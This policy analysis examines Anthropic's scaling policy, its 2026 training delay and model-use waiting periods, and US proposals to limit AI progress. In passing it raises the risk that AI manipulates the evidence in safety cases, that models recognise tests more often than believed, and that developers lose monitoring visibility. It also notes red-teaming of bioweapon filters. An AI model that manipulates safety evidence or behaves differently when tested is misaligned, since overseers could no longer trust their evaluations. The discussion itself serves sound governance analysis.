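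- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and test its own auditing methods;
- become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so.

Anthropic's safety roadmap sets out much of this work in detail, but the policy describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken goals just because it failed to reach them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

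Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry than it commits to doing alone. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed attackers could not steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. By this stage AI may be doing much of the analysis behind that argument, so the developer should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these standards alone because, if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

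The firmer duties are about disclosure. When a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments, including on whether the redactions are reasonable.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model over the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a convincing case for safety, and its own protections are worse. Neither situation is likely now, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and reveal little about their safeguards. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

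It is also unclear whether the November decision triggers the review. The review requirement applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's decision was about its overall pace. Zinner reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Anthropic could therefore have met its threshold without having a model that the requirement covers.

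### How far the planned work had got

Anthropic finished its work on finding ways around its own safeguards on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It built an automated system to look for weaknesses and compared the results with those from outsiders who tested its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, which covered only chemical and biological weapons. Better filters make a released model harder to misuse, but they do little to reduce the risks of AI building AI.

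Security was less advanced. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring in the autumn and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The number does not show how serious the issues were or how many remain, and fixing them is not the ambitious research described in the plan. Anthropic decided that its security was not yet good enough for it to train the next generation of models.

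Anthropic's August Risk Report describes automated checks of internal AI use after the fact and some controls that can block an action. The plan for logging and review is broader because it covers all critical development work, including what people do. Anthropic warned in its November filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. If that warning is right, Anthropic will need the broader coverage.

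Anthropic already carries out alignment assessments. Partly on that basis, it considers it very unlikely in its August report that its models have severe hidden misalignment in all settings, but it acknowledges that they may recognize tests more often than it believes. Claude also reviewed the assessment, which may catch mistakes but makes Anthropic more dependent on the kind of evidence it warns about in its policy.

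### Why internal use matters more than release

A model can speed up AI research as soon as the developer's own staff can use it. The critical moment for automated research is therefore internal deployment, which can come long before release, whereas release is a critical moment for biological weapons because it gives outsiders access to the model. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never be released.

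A law that requires testing or a safety report only before release can miss the models that matter most, because a company can keep using a model for research without releasing it. The company may even have more chips for that research, since it isn't serving the model to customers. The lost revenue would eventually limit how many chips it could buy, but not right away.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports two decisions that differ in their effect on research. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which protects the public but does not by itself slow research. While it tested one frontier model and strengthened its monitoring, it also limited internal use of that model, which can slow research.

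Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analyzed. But if AI had doubled the pace of progress, the company would make two months of normal progress in those 30 days. Amodei, the chief executive, now wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step. That would allow a check before the model affects research.

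### The slowdown of late 2026

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace and proposed three steps, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping limits on chip exports. Anthropic has since taken the first step by giving METR and two other organizations this access. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

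In the November essay, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into better capabilities.

The training delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because research continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as a postponement of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In the earlier example of a doubled pace, software becomes 27 times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late uses methods almost one and a half times as efficient, so the delayed model is also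 better.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept applying it, because each new model would have to wait before helping to build the next. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

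A long wait also limits the speed of the feedback loop in which a company uses each model to build the next. If every model has to wait 90 days, a company can complete at most four rounds a year, however fast its AI works. With a 14-day wait, the limit is 26 rounds, far more than any company completes now. But the rule would have to cover small improvements too, as Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume, because otherwise a company could make many minor updates without ever triggering it.

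Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check, and could tell outsiders what they find if the company allows it.

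There is still a good case for both measures. Six weeks of security work can make theft less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. The wait lets Anthropic practice a technique it may need to use for much longer, as Lifland also argues. Amodei also hopes to pressure rivals by showing that such steps are possible. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which at least gives other companies little reason to think investors will punish a short delay.

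Setting an example for other developers may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, also pushes others to race toward superintelligence, and that its standards are still far too low. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume the research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks very low risk requires many years of slower progress, which American companies cannot achieve alone.

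In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's proposal for limits that AI companies could share. The limits would be based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, together with other measurements. A company would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve and pointed out drawbacks. For example, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit while that stage made its models much more capable.

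### Proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed limits that companies could not drop on their own, but none had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, after many of the forecast dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

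A legal limit on the rate of progress would also need an agreed way to measure it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on how it built the scale, and a company could challenge any limit that relied on one such choice. Inspectors could more easily check a waiting period or a cap on the chips used for research. Amodei is open to compute limits but prefers to block training and deployment until safeguards are good enough, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers compute caps.

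Other lawmakers want a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Deciding what to ban is difficult. Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI for routine tasks such as writing code to filter training data. A broad ban could outlaw that work, while a ban that applied only when no human was involved might let a company comply by having someone approve each step without understanding it. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it regulates when a company may use a new model, not how much people must contribute.

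### Who should see the evidence

Lawmakers cannot judge how urgent these limits are without knowing how fast AI research is accelerating. With the subpoena Piper proposed, Congress could compel Anthropic to hand over what it refused to give Byrne's committee. Because rivals might use the material to speed up their own research, Congress would have reason to read it in private.

The November decision makes the dispute more important. Anthropic based the decision on forecasts, some of which it has kept private. As Zinner notes, the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. Anthropic could publish the expected pace, the period it covers and its confidence in the forecast without explaining how it trains its models. Those figures might encourage rivals to invest more in automated research, but Anthropic has already told them that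 it expects the pace of progress to double.
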